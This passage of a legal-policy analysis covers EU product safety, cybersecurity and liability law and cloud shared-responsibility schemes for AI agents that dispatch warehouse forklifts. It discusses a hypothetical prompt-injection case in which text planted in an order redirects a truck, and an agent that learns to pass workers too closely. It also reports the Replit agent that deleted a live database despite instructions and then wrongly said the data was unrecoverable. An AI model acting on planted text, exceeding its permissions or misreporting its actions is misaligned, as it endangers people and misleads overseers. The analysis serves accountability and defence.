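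The agent may not last as long. The Act lets vendors set a shorter support period for software that becomes unavailable when a subscription ends. A vendor may also stop supporting an old version if customers can move to the latest one at no extra cost. This second rule suits ordinary software better than an agent, because moving a warehouse agent to the latest version may mean a new model that takes corners differently, as in Change E.

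Manufacturers must provide security updates separately from new functions where this is technically feasible. It often won't be feasible with a trained model, because making the model less likely to act on planted text usually means training it further, which can affect its other behaviour. The FAQs allow a combined update when the fix itself requires a change in function. The builder would then have to retest the trucks' driving before it could safely install the fix.

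Customers may postpone updates or opt out of automatic ones. Under recital 56, the automatic-update rules do not apply where users would not expect automatic updates, especially in industrial settings where an update could interfere with operations. According to the FAQs, the manufacturer is not responsible under the Act if the customer doesn't install an update. A warehouse manager who refuses to install a new model in the busiest week of the year may be making the safer choice that week, but the agent remains open to the known attack.

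### Reporting an attack

One part of the Act already applies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents, including those in products sold before December 2027 (Jones Day, 2026). According to Thomas Murray, manufacturers must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the problem and a fuller notification within 72 hours. A final report is due within 14 days of a fix for a vulnerability, or within a month for an incident. Manufacturers file these reports through a platform run by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which passes them to the responsible national response team.

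The manufacturer must also inform affected users. So if one warehouse suffers the attack in Change C and the builder learns of it, the builder should warn its other customers, who may have connected the same supplier.

The manufacturer may never learn of the attack, because the order text is in the operator's systems and the operator has no duty under the Act to pass it on. The duty to report begins only when the manufacturer is aware of the attack, which under the guidance means being reasonably certain of it after a prompt first assessment. According to the FAQs, the reporting duty does not oblige manufacturers to monitor their products for attacks, so a manufacturer that collects little data from its trucks will have fewer reports to make. From December 2027, manufacturers must also test products regularly and provide a contact point for reports, which will reduce the advantage of collecting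 little data but not remove it.

cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), an independent guide with later updates, reports that at launch the platform did not record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability. If the timing is disputed, manufacturers have to prove when they became aware from their own records.

The Act's reporting duty requires reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability. It therefore does not apply when a warehouse employee discovers, with a harmless test order, that outside text can redirect a truck, even if the employee tells the builder. The builder may report the discovery voluntarily and, once the main duties apply, must fix the problem if the risk requires it.

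### An operator that modifies a product for its own use

Under Article 3(30) of the Cyber Resilience Act, a substantial modification is a change after sale that affects the product's compliance with the essential cybersecurity requirements or alters the purpose for which the manufacturer assessed it. This definition is wider than the Machinery Regulation's, which also requires the change to call for new guards, protective devices or stability measures. Recital 39 gives the example of a new input element that an application must check for harmful content. Connecting an agent to an order system is very similar, if the manufacturer did not foresee the connection. The guidance also gives the example of a product that only monitored something and then starts to control it. If a warehouse bought an agent to report on stock and later allowed it to dispatch trucks, that would probably be a substantial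 modification.

However, a warehouse that makes such a change only for its own use does not become the manufacturer. Under Article 22, whoever carries out the modification becomes the manufacturer only if they then make the modified product available on the market, which means supplying it to somebody else in the course of business. IBF Solutions includes this condition, but Orrick's summary omits it. The FAQs similarly exclude products that a firm makes for its own use. By contrast, the European Union's Machinery Regulation treats a firm that builds a machine for its own use as a manufacturer.

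The exemption ends if the warehouse sells or hires out the modified trucks. A logistics firm that connects its own order feed could therefore become the manufacturer when it later sells the fleet second-hand. It would then have to prove that an agent it cannot examine is secure, although its duties would cover only the modified parts if the change did not affect the security of the whole product. The safest course would be to undo the modification before the sale. The position is less clear for a contractor that modifies a customer's trucks and returns them, because the customer owned them throughout.

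An operator may still have security duties under the NIS2 Directive (Directive (EU) 2022/2555), which regulates organisations rather than products. It applies mainly to medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors. These include food wholesale, courier services and several kinds of manufacturing, but not ordinary warehousing, so whether a warehouse firm is covered depends on its other business. National laws may go further than the directive.

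A warehouse that falls under NIS2 must manage the risks to its network and information systems, including risks from its suppliers, and its management must approve the measures. It would have to consider whether the order system is trustworthy and what the agent can do with the text it receives. The warehouse must report significant incidents to the national authority or response team, and give an early warning within 24 hours. An attack that injured a worker would probably count as significant, but the directive does not clearly require the warehouse to tell the truck's builder about the attack.

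NIS2 also applies to cloud providers of medium size or larger, which probably includes many vendors of hosted agents. Such a vendor must secure its organisation and services even if its agent is not a product under the Cyber Resilience Act. But NIS2 does not require the vendor to give the truck's builder a conformity declaration or a support period for the agent. A small warehouse outside NIS2 has no general cybersecurity duty under either law, but as an employer it must still keep its trucks safe.

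### Section 1.1.9 of the Machinery Regulation

Section 1.1.9 requires the builder to design the machine so that connecting another device to it, including a remote device that communicates with it, does not lead to a hazardous situation. The builder must also identify safety-critical software and data and protect them from accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which software it needs to operate safely, and it must collect evidence of interventions in its software and changes to the software or its configuration.

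The rule on connections seems to cover Change C. The remote device communicating with the machine is the order system if the agent is part of the machine, and the agent's own server if the agent is separate. The builder could argue that the connection worked as intended and that only the message was dangerous, but a connection can hardly cause harm except through what it transmits. A better argument is that section 1.1.9 concerns corruption, and that the attacker corrupted nothing because the software and its settings stayed the same. Section 1.2.1 weakens that argument, because it requires control systems to withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts by third parties that could lead to a hazardous situation.

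The record of changes would be of limited help to an investigator. If the setting that connects the order system is on the truck, the record should show that somebody at the warehouse made the connection on a particular day. It need not contain the planted sentence, since an incoming order does not change the configuration. If the operator made the connection in the vendor's cloud account, the truck may have recorded nothing. The available evidence could therefore show the operator's part in the accident much more clearly than the attacker's or the vendor's.

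Meeting the Cyber Resilience Act does not automatically satisfy section 1.1.9. According to the FAQs, a machine covered by both laws must meet both sets of requirements and go through both conformity assessments, although evidence from one can help with the other. A forklift run by an agent may have strong passwords and prompt updates, and so comply with much of the Act, but still be dangerous if it acts on an unsafe order that was properly delivered. Poor data security may also leave the forklift physically safe if its limits hold whatever orders it receives.

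Builders have little official help in meeting section 1.1.9. In November the expert group endorsed a chapter of the Commission's guide that covers it, along with the part of section 1.2.1 on outside influences. According to IBF Solutions, the Commission has published the chapter only as a temporary, partial version and may still make minor adjustments.

The planned standard, EN 50742, would give a builder more protection than the guide, because a machine that follows a standard listed in the EU's Official Journal is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. According to European Commission minutes from April, public consultation on the draft had finished in February and publication was planned for October. In late August, Intertek's *Understanding how Harmonized Standards and the EU Official Journal Support Compliance* (2026) described the standard as still in development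 and noted that most existing machinery standards do not cover section 1.1.9. An IBF Solutions page last updated on 11 November still used the standard's draft number, prEN 50742. Until the standard is listed, builders must justify their own solutions.

Several position papers asked the Commission to delay the cybersecurity parts of sections 1.1.9 and 1.2.1 to match the Cyber Resilience Act. The request had some merit, because builders have to design for section 1.1.9 almost eleven months before the Act's main duties start and may then have to revise the same controls. But a delay would have left connected machines without specific rules against dangerous connections for most of 2027. In April the Commission said it did not expect to support a delay. A manufacturers' representative suggested preparing a "Plan B" in case the standard was late.

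### What each firm gains

Vendors benefit when an agent accepts orders only through their own connector, because the agent is easier to test and defend and customers find it harder to leave. This restriction can be useful, since a connector that passes on product numbers and quantities but no free text would have stopped the attack in Change C. But if the approved connectors are expensive or few, warehouse staff will look for ways around them, perhaps by pasting orders into the agent's instructions, where the model may give the text more weight than it would in an order.

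Safe defaults similarly help the vendor even if most customers change them. The vendor can show that it delivered the agent with outside connections switched off, so it has less reason to make the connected agent safe, even though customers pay for an agent that can connect. The duty to plan for foreseeable use counters this only if an authority examines how customers run the product. The Act's treatment of hosted services also gives vendors a reason to offer the agent only as a remote service and so avoid the manufacturer's duties altogether.

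Operators can connect systems, reset settings and postpone updates without becoming manufacturers under the Cyber Resilience Act. A warehouse can therefore correct a problem quickly, but it can also keep an insecure connection because removing it would slow the packing line.

Neither law rewards an operator for reporting a weakness. Other warehouses would get most of the benefit, while the operator would have to admit that it had connected an unchecked source. The builder might respond by switching off a feature the operator needs. Thomas Murray advises customers to require vendors by contract to pass on reports of exploited vulnerabilities promptly. A builder could likewise require its customers to report weaknesses, and it would get more reports if it promised not to use them against the customer and to provide a fix or a safe workaround before disabling the connection.

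## Shared-responsibility models in cloud computing

A vendor that offers its agent only as a hosted service will usually have no manufacturer's duties for it under the Cyber Resilience Act. Its duties to its customers then depend largely on documents it writes itself. For more than a decade, cloud providers have published lists of which tasks are theirs and which are their customers', and they have recently written new ones for AI agents.

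### How the lists work

A cloud provider rents out computers, storage and software over the internet. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, separates security "of" the cloud from security "in" the cloud. AWS protects the buildings, hardware, networks and the software that runs its services, while customers protect whatever they put in the cloud.

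The division of responsibility between AWS and its customers depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare virtual server has to update the operating system, patch its own applications and configure the firewall. If it rents storage instead, AWS runs the operating system and the platform, and the customer decides who may open the files and whether to encrypt them. In both cases, each side patches its own software and trains its own staff.

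The customer's share never reaches zero. According to Microsoft, customers always remain responsible for their data, devices, accounts and access rights.

A warehouse that ran an openly available model on rented servers would have to secure almost everything itself. If it bought a finished dispatching service, it would mostly control who can log in and choose the settings. But the vendor of that service is probably a cloud customer too, so there are two lists of responsibilities, one between the cloud provider and the vendor and one between the vendor and the warehouse. Nobody has to check that the two lists are consistent. The vendor can assign the warehouse a task that the cloud provider left to the vendor, although the warehouse has never seen the first list.

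### Who does what for an agent

Microsoft divides AI services into the platform that runs the model, the application people use, and the way they use it. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, but a provider can hand a task to the customer by offering a security control as a setting. Microsoft advises organisations to start with finished products, which require the least expertise.

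AWS goes into more detail for its "harness", ready-made software that runs an agent by passing instructions to a model and carrying out the tool calls the model requests. AWS's *Security and access controls* makes the company responsible for session isolation, the harness's code, the network and the patching of the operating system's core. The customer must control permissions, check the model's settings, prevent prompt injection and make sure the agent's instructions come from trusted sources. The harness checks the structure of a request but does not inspect its meaning or restrict the agent's behaviour.

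Responsibility is divided differently when the vendor sells a finished agent. AWS sells one that tests customers' systems for security holes, and says its own responsibilities include protecting the AI models and the testing agents.

The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, tried to write one scheme for everyone. Its *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) splits an AI system into five layers and aims for exactly one accountable party per component. The framework uses a planted-text attack on a customer-service chatbot as an example. The model's provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it, the platform provider for isolating customers from one another, the application's developer for checking inputs and limiting access to data, and the business that deployed the chatbot for deciding which data the chatbot could reach. This is fairer than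 leaving the whole problem to the customer, who cannot retrain the model.

| Task | AWS harness | Microsoft's agent service | Google's agent platform | CoSAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Customer | Customer | Customer | Deploying business, with the platform provider supplying the mechanism |
| Connected tools | Customer chooses and restricts them | Customer, and Microsoft disclaims responsibility for other firms' tools | Not listed | Application developer |
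| Instructions | Customer | Customer | Not listed | Customer on a platform, developer for a finished product |
| Human approval | Not listed | Customer, as a recommendation | Not listed | Developer builds the override, deploying business sets the policy |

Google Cloud describes the customer's tasks in general terms, such as controlling access, securing applications, monitoring and complying with the law. *Gemini Enterprise*, the entry on Google's product in the AI Agent Index, a survey of commercial agents, records no type of decision that requires user approval, although the user can pause or stop the agent.

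AWS covers approval in a separate scheme, *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix* (November 2025), which distinguishes agency, meaning what an agent may do, from autonomy, meaning how far it acts without a person. At the lowest of its four levels, the agent can only read. At the second, a person approves every consequential action. At the third, a person starts the task and the agent finishes it alone. At the fourth, the agent also starts tasks itself. The customer picks the level and must add stronger controls at higher levels. An agent that dispatches forklifts in response to incoming orders is at the fourth level. If it were moved down, someone would have to approve each trip, perhaps several hundred times a shift, and would probably approve everything without checking after the first hour.

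Under CoSAI's scheme, accountability shifts towards the vendor as an agent's autonomy rises. The user is mainly accountable for an agent that acts only on request. The application's developer takes over once the agent carries out approved plans or works within guardrails, and the agent platform's provider shares accountability with the developer once people only handle exceptions. This is sensible, because a warehouse cannot supervise decisions it never sees. But shared accountability fits badly with the rule of one accountable party, and it begins at the level of autonomy where accidents are hardest to attribute.

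These schemes are weak on physical safety. CoSAI's example table for human intervention allows up to ten seconds for an immediate halt after a safety violation. A truck moving at 1.5 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time.

### Industrial control systems

Factories divided security responsibilities before they had AI agents. IEC 62443, a series of international standards on the security of industrial automation, distinguishes the product supplier, who develops the equipment, from the service provider, who integrates or maintains it, and the asset owner, who runs the plant. Different parts of the series apply to each. The supplier must follow a secure development process and give guidance on how to harden the product. The integrator must design and configure the system competently. The asset owner must run a security programme for as long as the plant operates.

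The roles share a common security scale. The plant is split into zones, each with a target security level from 1 (protection against casual or accidental violations) to 4 (protection against skilled and well-funded attackers). A supplier states what level its component can reach when configured correctly. The integrator combines components to meet each zone's target and adds other protection where a component falls short. In the warehouse, the trucks' safety controllers would sit in one zone and the planner with its order connection in another, and only a short list of permitted commands could pass between them. That would limit the damage in Change C, in which an attacker redirected a truck by planting text in an order.

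The cloud lists have no role for an integrator, who makes other firms' parts work together safely on a particular site, on the assumption that the customer does this. The warehouse may have bought its trucks from a builder who installed them and its agent from a vendor who never visited, in which case nobody integrated the two. IEC 62443 does not solve this by itself, because it is voluntary unless a contract or law requires it, but a buyer can use it to ask each bidder which role it accepts.

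In December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Cyber Security Centre and partner agencies in several other countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The agencies advise plant owners to find out from vendors which products contain AI and where, to keep a person in the loop for important decisions, and to plan for the AI's failure. They also advise against letting language models make safety decisions. Under that advice, the packers' safety should never depend on an instruction telling the agent to "drive slowly near the benches".

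This guidance fits the forklift problem much better than the cloud lists do, but it is mainly for critical infrastructure, such as power and water, and is not binding. It also leaves most of the work to the plant's owner, who has to get information from vendors that have no general duty to give it.

### What the contracts add

Cloud providers write the lists of responsibilities, and customers accept them or buy elsewhere. The lists divide tasks but do not specify who pays when someone neglects one. CoSAI acknowledges this and leaves liability and remedies to regulation, contracts and company policy.

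The contracts are less generous than the word "shared" suggests. In its 2025 version, Amazon's standard customer agreement limits the company's liability to what the customer paid for the service concerned in the previous twelve months. The standard business terms of OpenAI and Anthropic from the same year use a similar twelve-month cap. All three exclude most indirect losses, such as lost profits. If a warehouse pays €60,000 a year for its agent and a collision costs it €900,000, the cap would leave it with at least €840,000 of the loss, unless it has negotiated something better or the law overrides the clause. (The law restricts such clauses more when the claimant is an injured person.)

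Vendors promise to cover some claims by outsiders, an arrangement called an indemnity. OpenAI and Anthropic promise to defend business customers against claims that the service or its output infringes someone's intellectual property, with exceptions such as infringement caused by the customer's own changes. They make no similar promise for physical injuries. Amazon's agreement requires the customer to indemnify Amazon against outsiders' claims about the customer's use of the services.

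Specific features can come with harsher terms. Microsoft's notes on Foundry Agent Service, a platform for building agents, disclaim responsibility for any outside system that a customer connects, which in Change C would include the supplier's order system. Customers who use the platform's browser automation tool accept responsibility and liability for all use of it, including by people who use the agents they build. Microsoft also tells customers to avoid uses in which the system could cause significant physical injury. A vendor that built a forklift dispatcher on this platform would be ignoring that advice, unless separate limits on the trucks kept the agent's mistakes harmless. After an accident, Microsoft could point to this warning, which the warehouse might never have read.

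How firms divide tasks among themselves need not matter to outsiders. CoSAI describes a Canadian case in which an airline's chatbot contradicted the airline's actual policy on bereavement fares, and the airline had to pay the customer 812.02 dollars.

### Three incidents

In 2019 an attacker exploited a badly configured firewall that the US bank Capital One ran on AWS. The attacker made one of the bank's servers request temporary passwords from an internal Amazon service, which gave access to far more files than the server needed. The breach exposed data on about 106 million people. In 2020 a US bank regulator fined Capital One $80 million for failing to assess the risks properly before moving to the cloud, but did not fine Amazon.

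The outcome matched the published list, which made firewalls and permissions the customer's job. But Amazon's password service had made the mistake much more damaging, and a few months after the breach Amazon released a version that was harder to exploit. Customers had to switch to it themselves at first. Some of today's agent products divide responsibility in a similar way. According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, any code running in an agent's virtual machine can obtain the passwords for the agent's role, so the customer must keep that role's permissions narrow.

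In 2024, criminals used stolen passwords to log in to customers' accounts at Snowflake, which stores and analyses companies' data in the cloud. Investigators warned about 165 organisations that they might be affected. Snowflake's own systems had not failed, and the accounts lacked a second login step that customers were free to use. However, administrators had no simple way to require that step for every employee until Snowflake added one that July. From October 2024, Snowflake required it by default for people who log in to new accounts with a password, and it later announced an end to password-only logins for existing accounts. Changing the default did more to protect accounts than 165 customers had managed separately, although Snowflake's listed responsibilities had not required the change.

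In the third incident, in July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company whose product writes and runs code. The agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than a thousand executives and companies, although Lemkin had told it to change nothing. It then told him, wrongly, that the data could not be recovered. Most lists of shared responsibilities make the customer responsible for instructions and permissions. Lemkin had given a clear instruction, but models do not always follow instructions. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company began to separate test databases from live ones automatically.

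AWS gives its own customers similar advice. It says a model cannot reliably enforce limits on itself, so fixed controls outside the agent should determine which tools, operations and data the agent can reach. A customer who can only write instructions therefore does not really control the agent, and a vendor that lists instructions as the customer's task should also supply the fixed controls.

A customer's mistake can also combine with an agent's conduct. For example, a warehouse might connect a test agent to its real trucks by mistake, and the agent might then ignore an instruction not to move them.

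A task list would make the warehouse responsible for the connection and, at best, the vendor responsible for the agent's conduct. Each firm would hold half the evidence, and each would have a reason to stop investigating once it found the other's mistake.

### Settings as a way of moving responsibility

Adding a setting benefits a vendor because the product suits more buyers and a bad choice becomes the customer's misconfiguration. The vendor therefore has less reason to make the choice easy to get right.

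Default permissions are an example of how this happens without bad intent. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that AWS's setup tool gave new agents such broad permissions that an attacker who took over one agent could read other agents' memories. AWS then added a warning to its documentation that these permissions were for development and testing. AWS cannot know what each agent will need, and a strict default would make many first attempts fail. But AWS only has to write a one-paragraph warning, while every customer has to narrow its own permissions, and some will not notice that they need to.

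Publishing a limitation can have the same effect. Microsoft lists the lack of human approval as a known limitation of its Agent 365 product and plans to address it later. Until then, a customer that needs approval has to arrange it another way or do without it.

Providers can also add to the customer's tasks after the sale. Securosis, a security research firm, accepts the premise of shared responsibility that the customer owns the configuration. But it objects that Amazon introduced a new data-retention setting at the same time as new models, which gave customers' lawyers little time to consider it. A warehouse would have the same difficulty if a vendor's overnight update added a setting for how closely trucks may follow one another, and the setting was already switched on.

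Reputation sometimes pushes vendors the other way. Snowflake and Replit both changed their products after incidents that their lists would have let them blame largely on customers, because the news reports named them. A vendor whose agent runs in a warehouse faces less of this pressure, since after a collision the local newspaper would probably name the warehouse and perhaps the maker of the truck, but not the firm that supplied the route planner. Large customers can press vendors instead by refusing to buy until the defaults are safer, but a warehouse with twenty trucks has little bargaining power. The Cyber Resilience Act will require secure defaults for the products it covers.

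Lists of who is responsible for what are still useful to a careful buyer. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, treats agent security as a task shared among developers, deployers and users. A buyer who asks which of them does each job can find the gaps before an accident happens. Srinivasan and Rao (2026) mention a 2025 case in which an agent integration exposed more than 700 companies' Salesforce environments, where they keep customer records, to an attacker for ten days without triggering an alert. Somebody should have been watching that connection, and a list of who does each job would at least have shown whether anyone was assigned to watch it.

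### The slow zone and the learning agent

In Change B, the operator switched off the slow zone around the packing benches. Under a shared-responsibility list, the customer is responsible because it misconfigured the product. This is partly right, because a manager knowingly removed a protection that the instructions required. But the list takes the available settings as given, so it doesn't address whether the builder should have let anyone switch the zone off from a menu at all, a question that arises under the Machinery Regulation.

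The list is also based on the assumption that the customer has a strong interest in configuring the product well. A company that leaves its own trade secrets open suffers directly. But the manager who switched off the slow zone gained faster packing, while the temporary worker bore most of the danger. Capital One's customers were in a similar position to the worker, but they had a bank regulator that could impose a large fine. The warehouse's nearest equivalent is the workplace inspectorate, which may not learn about the disabled zone until somebody is hurt.

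Applying AWS's advice about fixed controls to the truck would have prevented the collision, but none of the lists requires the builder to lock the zone.

Change D involved no misconfiguration to assign to either party. The operator left a learning feature on, as delivered, and the agent gradually began passing people more closely. AWS's list for its harness has no entry for learned behaviour. Elsewhere, AWS warns customers that agents learn and adjust, so one security review at launch is not enough, and recommends continuous monitoring against a record of normal behaviour. For the warehouse, that would mean measuring the gap between trucks and people every week. The builder may hold the truck sensor data that contains these measurements, and the warehouse may not know to ask for it.

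Under CoSAI's scheme, responsibility depends on how the agent learned. If it stored notes about earlier trips and consulted them later, the application's developer is responsible for limiting what it remembers. If the learning changed the model itself, the model's provider is accountable for that customisation, although the developer carries it out. The two cases look the same from the warehouse floor, so the operator would need the vendor's records to tell them apart.

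IEC 62443 does not help much either, because its security levels describe how capable an attacker a zone must resist, and Change D involves no attacker. The agent did what its objective rewarded, using valid permissions and the proper connection. The truck would still have come too close even if every firm had completed all its security tasks.

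## Who pays an injured person under the Product Liability Directive

The temporary worker in the warehouse example did not sign any of the contracts or task lists that the firms agreed among themselves. In the EU, the worker's claim against the firms that made the truck and its agent rests mainly on the new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024). The directive imposes strict liability, which requires the manufacturer of a defective product to compensate the people it injures even if the manufacturer took every reasonable care. The worker has to prove the injury, the defect and the causal link between them, but not that anybody was careless.

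The Directive covers products first supplied or used after 8 December 2026. A correction in May 2026 changed the original wording, "after 9 December", which would have left products from that day under neither the new law nor the 1985 directive it replaces. Older trucks stay under the 1985 rules, which also impose strict liability but leave it unclear whether software is a product. The Machinery Regulation starts to apply six weeks later, so a truck first supplied in between will fall under the new liability rules and the old safety rules.

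### How far the member states have got

The Directive takes effect through national laws, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. Many will be late. *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), a late-summer survey by the law firm Reed Smith, found that three states had finished (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania), twelve had draft laws and seven were at an early stage. Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known progress.

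Germany's parliament passed its new product liability law in early October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria finished consulting on a draft on 12 November, but as of 4 December the government had not yet put a bill before parliament, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

A worker in a member state that has missed the deadline for transposing the Directive cannot sue a private firm on the basis of the Directive alone. The court must interpret national law in line with the Directive as far as the wording of that law allows, and the worker may have a claim against the state for losses caused by the delay. For some time, identical collisions in Hamburg and Seville may therefore have different legal outcomes.

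Once every member state has passed its law, the results should be similar, because no state may be stricter or more lenient than the Directive except where the Directive allows it.

### What makes a truck or an agent defective

A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than EU or national law requires. The court asks what the public at large may expect, not what the warehouse agreed to in its order. According to recital 31 of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), in the text the Council published before adoption, warnings cannot make an otherwise defective product safe.

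Schroeder, Weiler and colleagues (2026) point out in *EU Trends and Developments* that breaches of the safety requirements in the Machinery Regulation, the AI Act or the Cyber Resilience Act can influence whether a court finds a product defective.

Software is a product however the vendor supplies it, including as a hosted service. A vendor that avoids the Cyber Resilience Act by hosting its agent is therefore still a manufacturer under the Product Liability Directive. The company behind the vendor's general-purpose model may also be liable if a court treats the model as a defective component. Liability is less certain for a company that only publishes a model's weights, because recital 13 excludes information and mere source code from the definition of a product. Free open-source software supplied non-commercially is exempt, but a builder that puts it into a truck is liable for its defects.

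The court must also consider how any ability to keep learning after sale affects a product. Under Recital 32, a manufacturer remains liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour and that behaviour causes harm. In Change D, where the agent gradually learned to pass people more closely, the builder gains little by proving that the truck kept a safe distance on the day of delivery, because the truck was already capable of learning the dangerous behaviour.

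### Which firms the worker can sue

The builder is liable for the truck as a whole, including any defective component that it integrated or let someone else integrate. If that component is the agent, its vendor is also liable. The worker can sue either firm or both.

The builder is not liable for the agent's defects, however, if the operator bought the agent separately and connected it through an open interface. Under recital 18, a manufacturer does not consent to a connection merely by making it technically possible, recommending certain brands or not prohibiting it. The worker can still sue the vendor, since the agent is itself a product. The truck itself may also be defective, because the court considers the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. A truck that obeys any outside command to drive past the packing benches at full speed could well be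 defective for this reason.

When a vendor is based outside the EU, as many are, its importer and its authorised representative in the EU are liable alongside it. If it has neither, the firm that stores and ships the product is liable too. These rules suit physical goods better than hosted software. If a warehouse subscribes to an agent directly from an American vendor, there may be no importer, because the warehouse does not supply the agent to anyone else. The worker might then have to enforce a judgment in the United States, unless the builder is also liable.

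A firm that substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, is liable as a manufacturer. The relevant safety law determines which changes are substantial. For a truck, the Machinery Regulation's narrow test applies, so an operator that switches off a slow zone will often not be liable as a manufacturer under the Directive either. Once the Cyber Resilience Act applies in full, its wider definition of substantial modification may also be relevant, and connecting the agent to an order system might then count as one.

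A court would probably find that an operator that substantially modified the truck also put it into service, because the recitals treat a substantially modified product as a new one that enters service when the modification is made. The operator could still argue otherwise, because the Directive defines putting into service as the first use of a product that has not previously been on the market, and the truck had been in use for a year.

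### Manufacturer's control and remote updates

A manufacturer of ordinary goods can escape liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it sold them. For example, the manufacturer of a brake hose does not pay if the hose was sound at delivery and a mechanic later damaged it. This defence is much weaker for software because of what the Directive calls the manufacturer's control.

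A product is within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer integrates or supplies a component, updates the software or modifies the product, or authorises or consents to somebody else doing so. It is also within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer is able to supply software updates, itself or through another firm, even if it never does so.

The manufacturer cannot rely on the defence that a defect arose after sale if the defect is due to any of the following within its control: software, an update, the lack of an update needed for safety, a substantial modification, or a "related service", meaning a digital service without which the product cannot perform one of its functions. The court judges the product's safety as of the time it left the manufacturer's control. A truck that its builder can still update in 2032 may therefore have to meet the safety expectations of 2032.

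In Change E, the vendor replaced the model overnight. The vendor cannot defend itself by arguing that the original agent drove safely, because the update was its own. If the builder agreed that the vendor could send updates, it cannot use this defense either, and it is liable even if it did not know about this particular update.

The Directive does not require anyone to provide updates, but a manufacturer that fails to supply a necessary one cannot rely on the defence. Recital 51 makes an exception where the owner does not install an update that the manufacturer supplied. A warehouse manager who postpones a security update could therefore restore the vendor's defence, but only for defects that arose after sale. The defence would not cover an agent's tendency to act on planted text, which was already present at sale.

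Manufacturers also have a defence if scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect at any point while the product was under their control. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible, not what the firm itself knew. The defence would be weak in Changes C and D, since researchers have described both planted instructions and systems that exploit gaps in their objectives. Member states may restrict the defence. Reed Smith reports that Finland will continue to exclude it, while Germany keeps it except for genetic engineering.

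The worker has three years to sue after learning of the injury, the defect and the firm responsible. The right to compensation normally ends ten years after the product reached the market, even if the manufacturer still controls the product. If a builder sold a truck in March 2027 and an update in 2036 caused a collision in 2038, the claim against the builder would have expired, unless the update was a substantial modification, which starts a new ten-year period. The worker may still have a claim against the vendor if the new version of the agent counts as a separate product with its own market date.

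### Evidence and presumptions

The worker cannot see the agent's logs or the detector's test results. Under Article 9, a worker who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. According to recital 42, the defendant may have to compile new documents from the evidence it holds. A court could therefore order a builder to produce a readable timeline from its trucks' data, possibly including the records of safety decisions that the Machinery Regulation requires it to keep for the authorities.

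Reed Smith warns companies that many member states do not protect communications with in-house lawyers from disclosure. A vendor might therefore have to disclose an email in which its in-house lawyer discusses complaints about cornering.

The Directive leaves the disclosure of evidence held by third parties to national law. This is a serious gap in Change C, because the planted text is in the operator's systems and the operator will often not be a defendant. The worker may be able to find out how the agent works in general but not what it read on the morning of the accident.

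The court must presume that the product was defective in any of these cases:

- The defendant fails to disclose evidence that the court ordered it to disclose.
- The worker shows that the product breached a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. Under recital 46, this includes a product that lacks the means of logging that the law requires.
- The worker shows that an obvious malfunction caused the harm during reasonably foreseeable use. The recital's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

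If the product is defective and the injury is typical of that kind of defect, the court must also presume the causal link.

A broader rule covers complex cases. If the worker would face excessive difficulties in proving the defect or the causal link, even after disclosure, the court must presume that element once the worker shows it is likely. Recital 48 lists machine learning as a source of such difficulty and adds that the worker need not explain how the AI system works. The Directive does not define "likely", but the recital contrasts it with the high degree of probability that national law often requires. Finland and Sweden have drafted wording that is less demanding than "excessive difficulties" and may conflict with the Directive.

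The defendant can rebut every presumption. For example, a builder with good records might show that the worker stepped out from behind a rack when the truck was 1 metre away, and that no reasonable detector and brake could have prevented the collision.

These rules avoid much of the attribution problem because the worker does not have to prove whether the new model, the old settings or the moved rack was decisive, as long as a defect in the truck or the agent was one cause of the injury.

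### Shared liability and the operator's fault

If the builder and the vendor are both liable, the worker can claim the full amount from either. The firm that pays can then recover a share from the other under national law. The bar on excluding liability protects only the injured person. The twelve-month liability caps in standard vendor contracts therefore don't bind the worker, but they may still limit what the builder recovers from the vendor. A builder may also agree not to recover a share from a small software firm, generally one with fewer than fifty employees and at most €10 million in turnover or assets.

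The vendor can avoid liability if it proves that the defect is attributable to the truck's design or to the builder's instructions. This defence matters when the model and the truck are each safe alone but dangerous together. If the builder chose the combination, the builder will probably bear the whole cost. The defence would be much harder to prove for a vendor that sent a new model without testing it on that truck.

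The operator's fault does not reduce what the builder and vendor owe the worker. Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability stays the same when the harm was caused by both a defect and the act of a third party, such as a careless warehouse manager or the attacker who planted the text. Only the fault of the injured person, or of somebody for whom that person is responsible, can reduce the compensation. A worker who walked into a closed aisle while looking at a phone might receive less. The employer's fault does not reduce the compensation, because a worker is not responsible for the employer.

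Article 13 applies only if the product was defective, so the builder's best defence in Change B is that the truck was safe until the manager switched off the slow zone. Arguing that the manager shares the blame would be a weaker defence.

### Why the claim often bypasses the employer

Many countries have compulsory accident insurance for workers that also protects employers from being sued. In Germany, the insurer pays for treatment, rehabilitation and lost earning capacity regardless of fault. In return, the worker normally cannot claim compensation from the employer unless the employer caused the accident intentionally. A warehouse that hires a temporary worker from an agency has the same protection. In France, a worker can obtain additional compensation if the employer committed an "inexcusable fault". The Netherlands has no comparable insurance scheme, and workers there can sue their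 employers.

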